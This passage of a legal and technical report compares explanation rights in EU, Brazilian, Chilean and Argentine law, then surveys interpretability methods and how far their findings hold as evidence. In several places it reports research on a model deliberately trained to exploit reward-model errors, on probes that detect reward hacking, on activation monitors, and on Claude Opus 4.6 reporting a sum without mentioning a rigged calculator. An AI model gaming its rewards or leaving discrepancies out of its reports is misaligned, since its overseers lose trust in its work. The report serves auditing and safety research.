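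Article 8 bis also omits the word "solely", which limits the equivalent rights under the GDPR and Brazil's LGPD to fully automated decisions. A Chilean job applicant could therefore argue that a decision "based on" automated processing includes one that a recruiter confirmed. The employer's best answer would be that the article's heading refers to automated individual decisions. If the courts side with the applicant, Article 8 bis will give her roughly what Article 86 of the AI Act adds to the GDPR, and she will not have to show that the system is high-risk.

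The law doesn't define "explanation", so in Chile too it is unclear whether an explanation must give causes, justifying reasons or both. CJEU judgments don't bind Chilean courts, but the law's wording on logic is so similar to the EU's that lawyers will surely cite the CJEU's judgment. The new agency could also settle part of the question through general instructions.

These provisions do not apply yet. The law was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, but in October the government asked Congress for another year so that firms and public bodies could adapt and the agency could issue its rules, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). The proposal left the substantive duties unchanged. Felipe Harboe, a former senator, suggested applying the law in stages and keeping the substantive rules in force, which might have prevented the delay to Article 8 bis.

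Congress postponed the start of Chile's data protection law to 15 October 2027, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reports that the Chamber's vote in mid-November left the postponement ready to become law. The postponement also brings forward the appointment of the data protection agency's board, and the government expects the agency to set criteria for applying the law before October. If the official gazette published the postponement before 1 December, an applicant rejected today has no right to an explanation under Article 8 bis.

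Until then she must rely on the 1999 law, which lets her ask what data an organisation holds about her and where it came from, but has no rule on automated decisions. An unusual rule on credit, added to the law in 2011, forbids anyone to predict or assess a person's commercial risk from anything other than objective information about overdue or dishonoured debts. A lender whose model used a customer's postcode would break this rule even if the model predicted defaults accurately. To win such a case, the customer would need to prove what the model used, but would not need an explanation in the ordinary sense.

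### The explanation right in Argentine data protection law

Article 20 of Argentina's data protection law, Law 25.326 of 2000, prohibits court decisions and administrative acts that evaluate human conduct based solely on a computer-generated profile of the person. The rule is stricter than most, and an act that breaks it is void. But its scope is very narrow, and it does not apply to private employers or banks. It also does not require anyone to explain a decision. A person who wanted to rely on it would first have to find out that the profile was the only basis.

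The right to an explanation comes from the regulator's interpretation of Article 15. The article requires organisations to answer requests for access to personal data clearly and without codes and, where necessary, to explain the terms they use in language that an average member of the public can understand. In Resolution 4/2019 the Agency for Access to Public Information, which enforces the law, interpreted this article as covering automated decisions. If an organisation makes a decision solely by automated means and it seriously harms a person's interests, that person may ask for an explanation of the logic applied in the decision.

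This is the only explanation duty in either country that a rejected applicant could invoke against a private employer in December 2026. It has two weaknesses. First, it again contains the word "solely", so an employer could argue that it doesn't apply because a recruiter glanced at the list. Second, a duty to explain the *terms* in an answer is quite different from a duty to explain the *logic* of a decision, so an employer could argue that the agency had gone further than the statute allows, as firms may argue about Peru's AI regulation.

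The European Commission recognises Argentina as a country with adequate data protection, so firms can transfer personal data there from the EU without extra safeguards. This gives Argentina good reason to keep its law close to the GDPR, and an Argentine court might well prefer the agency's reading because it does so.

As in Chile and Brazil, Argentine public bodies also have an older duty. Article 7 of Law 19.549, on administrative procedure, requires the national administration to state the reasons for every administrative act, whether or not an official used software.

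### Argentina's competing AI bills

According to a 2025 count, 43 AI bills were pending in the Argentine Congress. Under Law 13.640, a bill lapses if neither chamber approves it in the parliamentary year it was introduced or the next one. Without that approval, bills introduced in 2024 have already lapsed, and those from 2025 will lapse around the end of February 2027. Members often reintroduce lapsed bills, so any total includes proposals introduced for the second or third time.

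The bills also differ in kind. One from 2026 concerns algorithmic transparency in the public sector, another would require algorithmic impact assessments, and a third would create a general regime for the responsible use of AI. The fourth, Bill 2130-D-2025, restates the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) AI principles, which Argentina endorsed in 2019. Neither chamber appears to have approved any of the four.

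Under the OECD's principle on transparency and explainability, "AI actors", a term that includes both providers and deployers, should give meaningful information suited to the context and consistent with the state of the art. They should promote a general understanding of what AI systems can and cannot do, and make people aware when they are dealing with AI. They should also give affected people plain information about the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output, but only "where feasible and useful". People who suffer adverse effects should receive the information they need to challenge the output.

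The OECD added the words "where feasible and useful" when it revised the principles in 2024. Under the 2019 version, people should be able to challenge an outcome using easily understood information about the factors and logic behind it. A legislature that copies the principle has to choose between the two versions. Under the newer one, a bank that uses a large neural network could argue that explaining the logic behind an outcome was not feasible. Firms in Brazil could make a similar argument from the "state of the art" clause, but the Brazilian text requires effective measures in every case.

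Either version would also face the Catholic University's objection to the Chilean principles. The OECD wrote its text as a recommendation to governments, with "should" throughout. An applicant probably couldn't win a case by citing the principle unless a statute changed "should" to "must", named the person who can claim the information and gave an authority power to enforce it.

A law on algorithmic transparency in the public sector would make it clearer who must comply. It would not help an applicant whom a private company rejected, but it could help a claimant who lost a disability pension. How much it helped would depend on what the public body had to publish. Criteria and weightings would let her check whether the office had treated her case like others. For older software, publishing the source code is close to full disclosure, because the program contains the rules. If a program deducts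 ten points for each missing document, a competent reader can find the line that does it. A neural network's code doesn't contain what the network learned, which is stored in its weights. A law that required only source code would therefore reveal less about neural networks than about older software, even though neural networks are harder to understand.

An impact assessment, like the one in Article 25 of the Brazilian bill, is a documentation duty that a firm or public body normally meets before anyone uses the system. The pension claimant might learn from it that the software makes more mistakes about people with irregular work histories, which would be a useful lead. But an assessment written before the system is used can't include an explanation of the claimant's own decision, because that decision hasn't been made yet.

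A regime for responsible use could combine all of these duties, but its effect on an applicant would depend on details such as whether it gave her a right she could exercise herself. The Chilean bill suggests that a law can include transparency among its principles and its duties for high-risk systems without giving the affected person a right to request anything.

Argentina is also a federal country, and each province regulates its own administration. A national law on algorithms in the public sector would normally bind national bodies and invite the provinces to join. Some provinces may legislate before Congress does. In June 2026 the Senate of San Luis province approved "San Luis Innova", a bill from the Peronist opposition that would regulate AI and the use of algorithms by the provincial state, according to M24Digital's *El Senado aprobó la primera ley opositora desde la llegada de Poggi*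 (2026). The bill still needed the approval of the province's lower house. If it passes, a resident of San Luis could gain rights against the provincial housing office before she has comparable rights against a national ministry.

### The four jurisdictions compared

The table compares the four jurisdictions duty by duty. Every entry in the explanation column includes data protection law, either as the only source of the right or alongside an AI-specific rule. The entries for the Chilean bill follow the 2024 text and would change if the Senate adopted the government's replacement.

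| Jurisdiction | Notice duty | Interpretation duty | Explanation duty | Documentation duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, Article 50, since August 2026 | AI Act, Article 13, from December 2027 at the earliest | GDPR, Article 15, for solely automated decisions; AI Act, Article 86, with doubtful effect so far | AI Act, Article 53, since August 2025; Article 11, from December 2027 at the earliest |
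| Brazil | Bill, Article 5, for all systems | Bill, Article 18, for "results and functioning" | LGPD, Article 20, in force for solely automated decisions; bill, Article 6, for high-risk systems | Bill, Articles 18 and 25 |
| Chile | Bill, Articles 11 and 12, for limited-risk systems | Bill, Article 8, "transparency mechanisms" for high-risk systems | Apparently none in the bill; Law 21.719, Article 8 bis, postponed to October 2027 | Bill, Article 8, technical documentation and logs |
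| Argentina | Proposed only, through the OECD principles | Proposed only, through the OECD principles | Law 25.326, Article 15, as interpreted in Resolution 4/2019, for solely automated decisions | Proposed only, through impact assessments |

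## What mechanistic interpretability can show about a model

Some interpretability methods describe a model in general, for example by listing the concepts it represents. Others trace how it produced one output. The legal duties divide similarly, since the interpretation and documentation duties mostly concern the system and the explanation duty concerns one person's result.

Most recent research is on large language models, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce their answer one token at a time. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Nearly all interpretability methods start from these activations, which, unlike the model's weights, change with the text. If an employer's ranking software contains a language model, for example, one applicant's CV will produce different activations from another's.

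Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing whether the proposal is right. Researchers can also start from a concept, such as "career break", and look for whatever in the network corresponds to it. This is quicker, but they will find only the concepts they thought to look for.

### Sparse autoencoders

According to a widely held theory, neurons are hard to interpret partly because a language model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron contributes to several. Researchers train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. It takes in an activation and outputs a list of features, with a number for how active each one is.

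The autoencoder approximates an activation *x* as a weighted sum:

*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, a list of numbers as long as the activation, and it stays the same for every text. Each *a* is a number, zero or higher, that measures how strongly that feature is active at a given token, and *b* is a constant. The number of features, *n*, can run into the millions, but nearly all the values of *a* should be zero at any one token.

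A penalty during training keeps most of them at zero. In a common version, training makes this quantity as small as possible, where *x̂* is the approximation given by the weighted sum:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ)

The part before the plus sign measures the error. The rest is the penalty, which grows as more features become active or their values increase. Suppose the autoencoder can describe an activation with 5 features whose values add up to 6, leaving an error of 2, or with 40 features whose values add up to 20, leaving an error of 1. If λ is 0.1, the total is 2.6 for the short description and 3 for the long one, so training favours the short one. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 2.06 and 1.2, so training favours the long one. Researchers choose λ, so they partly decide how finely the method divides up a model's activity.

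The features come without names, so a researcher labels one by collecting passages of text in which it is active and working out what they have in common. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, label features this way and warn that their short labels miss considerable detail. Nobody could label millions of features by hand, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a system in which language models write the labels, and techniques for scoring the labels' quality.

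An audit of a deliberately flawed model shows some of what sparse autoencoders find and miss. Researchers at Anthropic had trained a version of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a sparse autoencoder and asked it to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour. The agent found features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting reward models. The researchers had trained this autoencoder only on generic text. Earlier work had succeeded with one trained on the same data as the flawed model, so a sparse autoencoder's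 findings depend heavily on the text used to train it.

Some researchers have recently returned to studying single neurons, which requires no extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested models with publicly available weights and found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They argue that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. If they are right, firms could examine a model's internals much more cheaply, but this work is only a few weeks old.

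### Probes

A probe, usually a very simple classifier, tests whether a researcher can read a chosen property from a model's activations. To build a probe that detects career breaks in software that ranks job applications, a researcher would run many applications through the model, some with a break and some without, and record each one's activation at one layer. Training then finds a weight for each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum is high for applications with a break and low for the rest. The trained probe can then score how likely a new application is to contain a break.

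Probes use little enough compute to run while a model is working. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well by cheating instead of doing the task. The company built probes that detect this signal in real time and at scale.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. First names and past jobs often reveal an applicant's sex, so a probe could probably recover sex from the activations of almost any language model that processes CVs. The model might still give a man and a woman with the same record the same score. To find out whether sex affects the score, a researcher has to change something inside the model and see whether the score changes.

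### Patching and removal

The simplest intervention is to remove a part of the model, for example by setting its activations to zero, and measure how the output changes. Activation patching is more precise because it replaces one part's activations with those from a different input.

In the ranking software, a researcher might prepare two versions of an application that differ only in a two-year career break. Suppose the version without the break gets a score of 71 and the version with it gets 62. The researcher records the activations from the run without the break. She then runs the version with the break again, but replaces the activations of one component with the recorded ones. In the notation of *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, the effect of component *k* is:

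Δ(*k*) = *F*(patched run) − *F*(unpatched run)

*F* is whatever the researcher measures, here the score. If the patched run gives 69, the effect is 7 points out of a difference of 9, so this component probably accounts for most of the career break's effect. If the score stays at 62, the component probably doesn't matter for this comparison.

The researcher repeats this for other components to find a candidate circuit. Even if each component has a large effect, the circuit may not need all of them, because two may perform the same function. She should therefore also remove the components from the candidate circuit one at a time and check that each removal makes the circuit match the whole model's behaviour less closely.

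Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) applied the same techniques to medical knowledge in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*. They used patching, layer removal and two other methods to map where each of five language models stores knowledge about patients' ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs. The maps are coarse and describe the models in general, so a hospital could learn from one which layers matter for knowledge about drugs, but not why the model recommended a particular drug to a patient.

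### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing produces a diagram of the steps between one prompt and one output. Anthropic published the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works, and the second paper, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Researchers begin by training a replacement model. A language model consists mainly of attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers that process the information at each token. The replacement model keeps the attention layers but replaces the neurons in the processing layers with interpretable features. These features resemble those of a sparse autoencoder, and a similar penalty keeps most of them inactive. But a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input, while these features are trained to reproduce the output of the original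 processing layers. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. To study a particular prompt, researchers therefore add correction terms for the replacement's errors and keep the attention layers' behaviour as it was in the original. The output then matches exactly, but nobody can interpret the correction terms, so they show how much of the computation the diagram leaves unexplained.

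From this version researchers compute an attribution graph, in which each point is a feature, an input token, a correction term or a possible output. The connection from feature *s* to feature *t* has the value

*A* = *a* × *w*

where *a* is the activity of *s* on this prompt and *w* is the strength of the link between them. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and its link to a "say Austin" feature has a strength of 2, it contributes 6. All the contributions to a feature add up to its activity, provided the total passes a threshold. A reader can therefore work backwards from the output and see how much each earlier feature contributed.

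Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so a program removes the least important ones. With the usual settings, it cuts the number of points to about a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of connections often remain. Researchers then group related features by hand and draw a simplified diagram.

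Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised the answer. In their attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active, so the model seems to have used both routes.

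They tested this on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step was real, because a memorised answer would not change so predictably.

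Their case studies include a rhyming couplet and a medical diagnosis. In the couplet, features for "rabbit", the final word of the second line, were active before the model started that line. But the researchers chose these examples because the method worked on them. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

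The original method also doesn't explain why the attention layers move information from one token to another. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the N and asked it to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The graph showed how "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" led to "DAG", but "National" seemed to have almost no influence. They suspect that "National" affected the attention layers, which the graph leaves out. For a rejected applicant, such a graph could show that information about her career break reached the score, but not why the model gave weight to that line of her CV. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later extended the method to attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025).

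### Translating activity into text

Several newer methods turn activations directly into words, whereas features need labels and graphs need an expert to interpret them. The Jacobian lens applies one fixed calculation at each layer to show which concepts the model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved this method in *Circuits Updates*. *LatentQA* describes a language model that answers open-ended questions about another model's activations. Training data for such a model is hard to find because researchers rarely know the correct description of an activation.

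Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this problem with a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two models. One takes a single activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. They train both models to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, so they treat a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

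This goal doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers started training with ordinary summaries of text. They found little sign of a code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. The published versions scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

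The method helped explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, as though the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they traced the fault to examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

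The method also did better than sparse autoencoders in the audit of the deliberately flawed model. Agents that used it could identify the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions that linked this to known errors in reward models.

These descriptions sometimes include invented details. They describe what an activation represents at one point, but not how the model computed it or used it afterwards, so they are not strictly mechanistic findings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suggest using them to form hypotheses and testing those with other methods. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum using a calculator the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it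 had already worked out the answer itself, and an attribution graph supported this.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have already translated activations into text as part of the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

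Lindsey gives two reasons that also matter outside the company. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output. Anthropic also has to investigate more cases of unwanted behaviour, and these investigations often depend on which factors in the context drove the model's decision, which is close to what the rejected applicant wants to know. But regulators will probably have to wait for a full description of a large model's mechanisms, since two of the leading teams are no longer mainly trying to produce one.

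### Findings about a model and findings about one output

Most of these methods can produce both kinds of finding, but few are equally good at both.

| Method | About the model in general | About one output |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Which concepts the model represents | Which features were active on this input |
| Probe | Whether a chosen property is readable across many inputs | Whether the property appears to be present on this input |
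| Patching and removal | Which parts a type of behaviour depends on, averaged over many inputs | Which parts changed this result |
| Circuit tracing | Links between features across prompts, so far hard to interpret | The main steps from this prompt to this output |
| Translation into text | Themes that recur across many texts | What the model represented at one point in this text |

An explanation of the applicant's score would need to combine them. A sparse autoencoder might show that the ranking software has a feature for career breaks, but this would be equally true for applicants who never took one. Running her CV through the model again would show whether the feature was active in her case. Only an intervention, such as suppressing the feature and checking whether her score of 62 rises, would show that the feature affected her score. A provider that stopped after the first or second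 step could easily give her a false explanation, because a feature can be active without affecting the result.

Generalizing from one output is also difficult. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the mechanisms they found operate beyond their examples, but say they cannot guarantee it. The career-break feature might lower a nursing applicant's score and have no effect on a driving applicant's. To say how the software generally handles career breaks, a provider would have to repeat the experiment on a large, varied sample of applications.

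Ameisen and colleagues took a more direct approach by examining the links between features in the replacement model without reference to any prompt. Many of these links were hard to interpret because they connect features that rarely matter at the same time. The researchers did explain how a model adds small numbers, but addition follows the same rules every time, unlike assessing job applicants.

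### Access, labour and computing

All these methods require more than sending a model questions and reading its answers. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, point out that most interpretability methods need direct access to weights and activations, which the developers of many of the most capable models do not release. Most employers therefore cannot use these methods, nor can any software provider that reaches another company's language model only over the internet.

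| Method | Access | Expert labour | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from the layer under study | Training the autoencoder and checking labels, which language models can write | A large training run for each model, then little |
| Probe | Activations from the layer under study | Collecting and labelling examples | Very little |
| Patching and removal | Ability to read and change activations | Designing comparable inputs and choosing what to measure | At least one run for each part and input tested |
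| Circuit tracing | Weights and activations | Labelling and grouping features, interpreting each graph, testing it | A very large training run for each model, then much less for each graph |
| Translation into text | Activations, and in practice a copy of the model | Reading the descriptions and checking them by other means | Training two more language models, then up to 500 tokens of text for each activation |

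Computing may be less of an obstacle than the table suggests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural language autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights. The main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 specialised chips, or 576 chip-hours, which a medium-sized company could afford to rent. They report that an autoencoder trained for one version of a model seems to work well on other versions adapted from it, although they didn't study this carefully. A provider that adapts a public model for recruitment might therefore be able to use an autoencoder that someone else has trained.

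The computation needed to *use* the method is a bigger problem. A two-page CV might contain 1,000 tokens, so describing the activation at every token of one layer would produce up to 500,000 tokens of text. A provider might do this for a single disputed decision, but is unlikely to do it for every applicant. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Probes are much better suited to checking every application, but they only detect properties that somebody chose in advance.

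Expert labour is probably the hardest cost to reduce. Orgad and colleagues note that the methods require a deep understanding of a model's internals and experience with specialised software, so people outside the field rarely adopt them. They also criticise the form of the results. A finding that two layers interact is of little use to a radiologist, who needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant signs. Somebody therefore has to translate the finding into the profession's terms, and must understand both the model and the profession well enough to notice when the translation is wrong.

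Much of the research also uses small models and simple tasks, often predicting a single token. Ranking and credit software is a more promising subject than a chatbot that writes a page of advice, because a numerical score is closer to these tasks than a long answer is. However, its input can be much longer than the prompts studied. A job application may run to several pages, while the Dallas prompt had about ten words, and attribution graphs grow quickly as the text gets longer.

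## How far a mechanistic finding can be trusted as evidence

Suppose the rejected applicant sues the employer, and an engineer from the software company testifies that a feature for career breaks lowered her score from 71 to 62. The judge has to decide how far to believe this testimony. That depends on the explanation's faithfulness, completeness and stability.

The engineer's claim is faithful if the feature lowered the score. An explanation is complete to the extent that it covers everything that influenced the output, so if the applicant's postcode lowered her score by another five points, the claim is faithful but incomplete. An explanation is stable to the extent that it stays the same when things that should not matter change, such as the wording of one line in the CV or the random numbers that start an analysis.

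An explanation for an affected person must above all be faithful, since the CJEU asks for the procedure "actually applied", but it can omit factors that made little difference. An explanation for someone auditing the system for an authority must also be complete and stable. An incomplete account might miss a discriminatory factor, and an auditor can't generalise from a result that another engineer couldn't reproduce. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, read the Act in roughly this way. In their view, Article 11 requires completeness in the technical file, but Article 86 does not require it. They also treat stability as mandatory under Article 86. That seems right, because an applicant who receives two different explanations of the same score can't rely on either.

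### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Researchers often accept a circuit as an explanation if it reproduces the model's behaviour on its own. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this criterion leads to a single explanation in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks on logic tasks and kept the networks small enough for a computer to list the possible circuits.

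One network learned XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could calculate this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are, or it could check separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first" and combine the results. A mechanistic explanation should establish which method the network uses and which parts of the network carry it out.

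This network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, 536 different sequences of logical steps fitted each circuit, giving more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible. The researchers also started from two methods and searched for each inside the network. They found both, in 159 arrangements altogether.

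As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but didn't solve the problem.

In the hiring case, one valid circuit might rely on the applicant's career break and another on her age. If both passed the same test, the software company could present whichever was easier to defend.

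Language models are much larger than these networks and learn from far more varied data, so the problem may be less severe in them. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. Their evidence from a larger network is modest. In a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has either at least that many or none.

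Conflicting explanations have also passed peer review. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes two published studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network learned group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A third study later showed that both were partly right and that their methods were not comparable. If an expert had relied on only one of the first two studies in court, the court would have had little reason to doubt its conclusions.

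There is no agreed way to choose among valid circuits. In the experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria from the theory of causal abstraction, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify any component it leaves out. But *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* cites later theoretical work suggesting that causal abstraction can be too permissive to be informative.

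### Features that depend on the random seed

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers determined by a "seed". In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small public language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the seed. Each autoencoder learned about 32,000 features.

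The researchers then paired every feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in the other. They counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Only 42% of the features were shared, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, a larger model. Many of the unshared features had a clear meaning, so an auditor who trains one autoencoder will probably miss some features that matter. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a definitive list of what the model uses.

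Later work makes this result less worrying. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of the model's activity in every run, so each run seems to divide that region differently. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the models, autoencoders and matching rules differ.

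But a small average effect is weak reassurance for an individual. Unstable features were active less often than stable ones and responded more to punctuation and fragments of words. A feature that responds to the abbreviation of one foreign university would hardly affect the average but could matter a great deal to that university's graduates.

Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the procedure on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The automatic labelling system still produced high-scoring descriptions of features, but far fewer of the features were stable. A convincing label is therefore much weaker evidence that a feature is real than its reappearance across runs. Providers can pool features from several runs, which gave the researchers a more stable set that approximated the model's activity at least as well.

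The usual performance tests don't show whether features are reproducible, as Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026). They trained autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million tokens and compared the features from the smaller runs with those from the largest. For one type of autoencoder on Google's Gemma-2-2B, the version trained on 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 29% of the features matched. With 5 million tokens, 2% matched. In one matched pair, the feature from the smaller run responded to words about cancer and other medical topics, while the feature from the larger run responded to mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility whenever a claim concerns individual features, as the engineer's testimony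 does.

### Comparison with simpler methods

Even a stable feature may add nothing if a simpler method works as well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They compared probes built from autoencoder features with five standard methods that use the model's activations directly.

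To imitate choosing a method in advance, the researchers picked the method that performed best on one set of examples and tested it on another. They did this with and without autoencoder probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe was the best choice for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including these probes slightly lowered average performance. Including them brought no meaningful gain when examples were scarce or unbalanced. With mislabelled examples, an autoencoder probe did no better than an ordinary one.

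One of their tests is particularly relevant to hiring. A feature for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 at detecting it in English sentences, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On French translations it scored 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A career-break feature might similarly miss an applicant who writes *Elternzeit*, the German word for parental leave. An engineer who trusted the label would wrongly report that the applicant's career break had played no part in the decision.

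Kantamneni and colleagues don't regard their work as a critique of sparse autoencoders as a whole, since detecting a known property is only one use for them. Results on steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations) are mixed. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which prompting and further training often did better than interpretability methods. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. But steering a model is a different task from establishing why it gave someone a low score, so the newer result doesn't overturn the older one.

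### What an intervention can still establish

An engineer can prove a narrow claim without a full or unique account of the model. If suppressing the feature raises the applicant's score from 62 back to 71, then that part of the model affected her score, even if many circuits fit the model's behaviour and another autoencoder would find different features. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge a pragmatic view of this kind, in which several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict or control the model.

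A court may need only a narrow claim. For example, a lawyer who wants to show that the software penalised career breaks doesn't have to explain the rest of the calculation. Orgad and colleagues similarly point out that partial insights can rule out hypotheses, although they are writing about engineers looking for the cause of a fault.

The engineer's claim could still be wrong. The feature may respond to something that often accompanies career breaks, such as part-time work. An intervention can also put the model into a state that no real application would produce, so the effect may be an artefact. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* adds that the choice of measure can change which components seem important. The engineer should therefore repeat the test with several comparison applications and more than one measure.

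Showing that a factor influenced a score is much easier than showing that it didn't. One sound intervention can show that the applicant's sex lowered her score. But if the engineer suppresses a feature for sex and the score stays the same, that proves little, because networks can contain redundant pathways that compensate when one is blocked. An employer that wants to prove its software ignored sex needs a complete account of how the model produced the score, which current methods can't give for a large model.

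### Input-level methods and written reasoning

The employer could also test the software from outside by changing the indications of sex in the CV and rerunning the software. Sovrano and colleagues assessed ten well-known examples of such input-level methods against the AI Act. They include SHAP, which divides a score among the inputs according to how much each contributed, and DiCE, which generates counterfactual explanations.

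The researchers used the published literature to mark each method from 1 to 5 on qualities such as stability. ChatGPT proposed the first marks, and the researchers revised every one. They decided which qualities each article requires and combined the marks into a score between 0 and 1. For Article 86, SHAP scored 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness (which includes stability) and 0.6 for simplicity. Its average of 0.8 was the highest of any method.

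Sovrano and colleagues warn that their marks only compare these ten methods with one another and that a score isn't proof of compliance. They write that a score can be read as a percentage of "regulatory alignment", but SHAP's 0.8 doesn't mean that it meets 80% of the legal requirements. Averaging also lets a high mark on one property offset a low one on another. Anchors, which explains a result with a short if-then rule, came second for Article 86 with 0.68, although it had the lowest possible mark for stability. Its brevity made up the difference, but a court is unlikely to accept an unreliable explanation because it is short.

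SHAP's top mark for faithfulness applies to exact calculations, and the faster approximations can be less faithful. The method also depends on assumptions, including that inputs vary independently, which age and years of experience don't.

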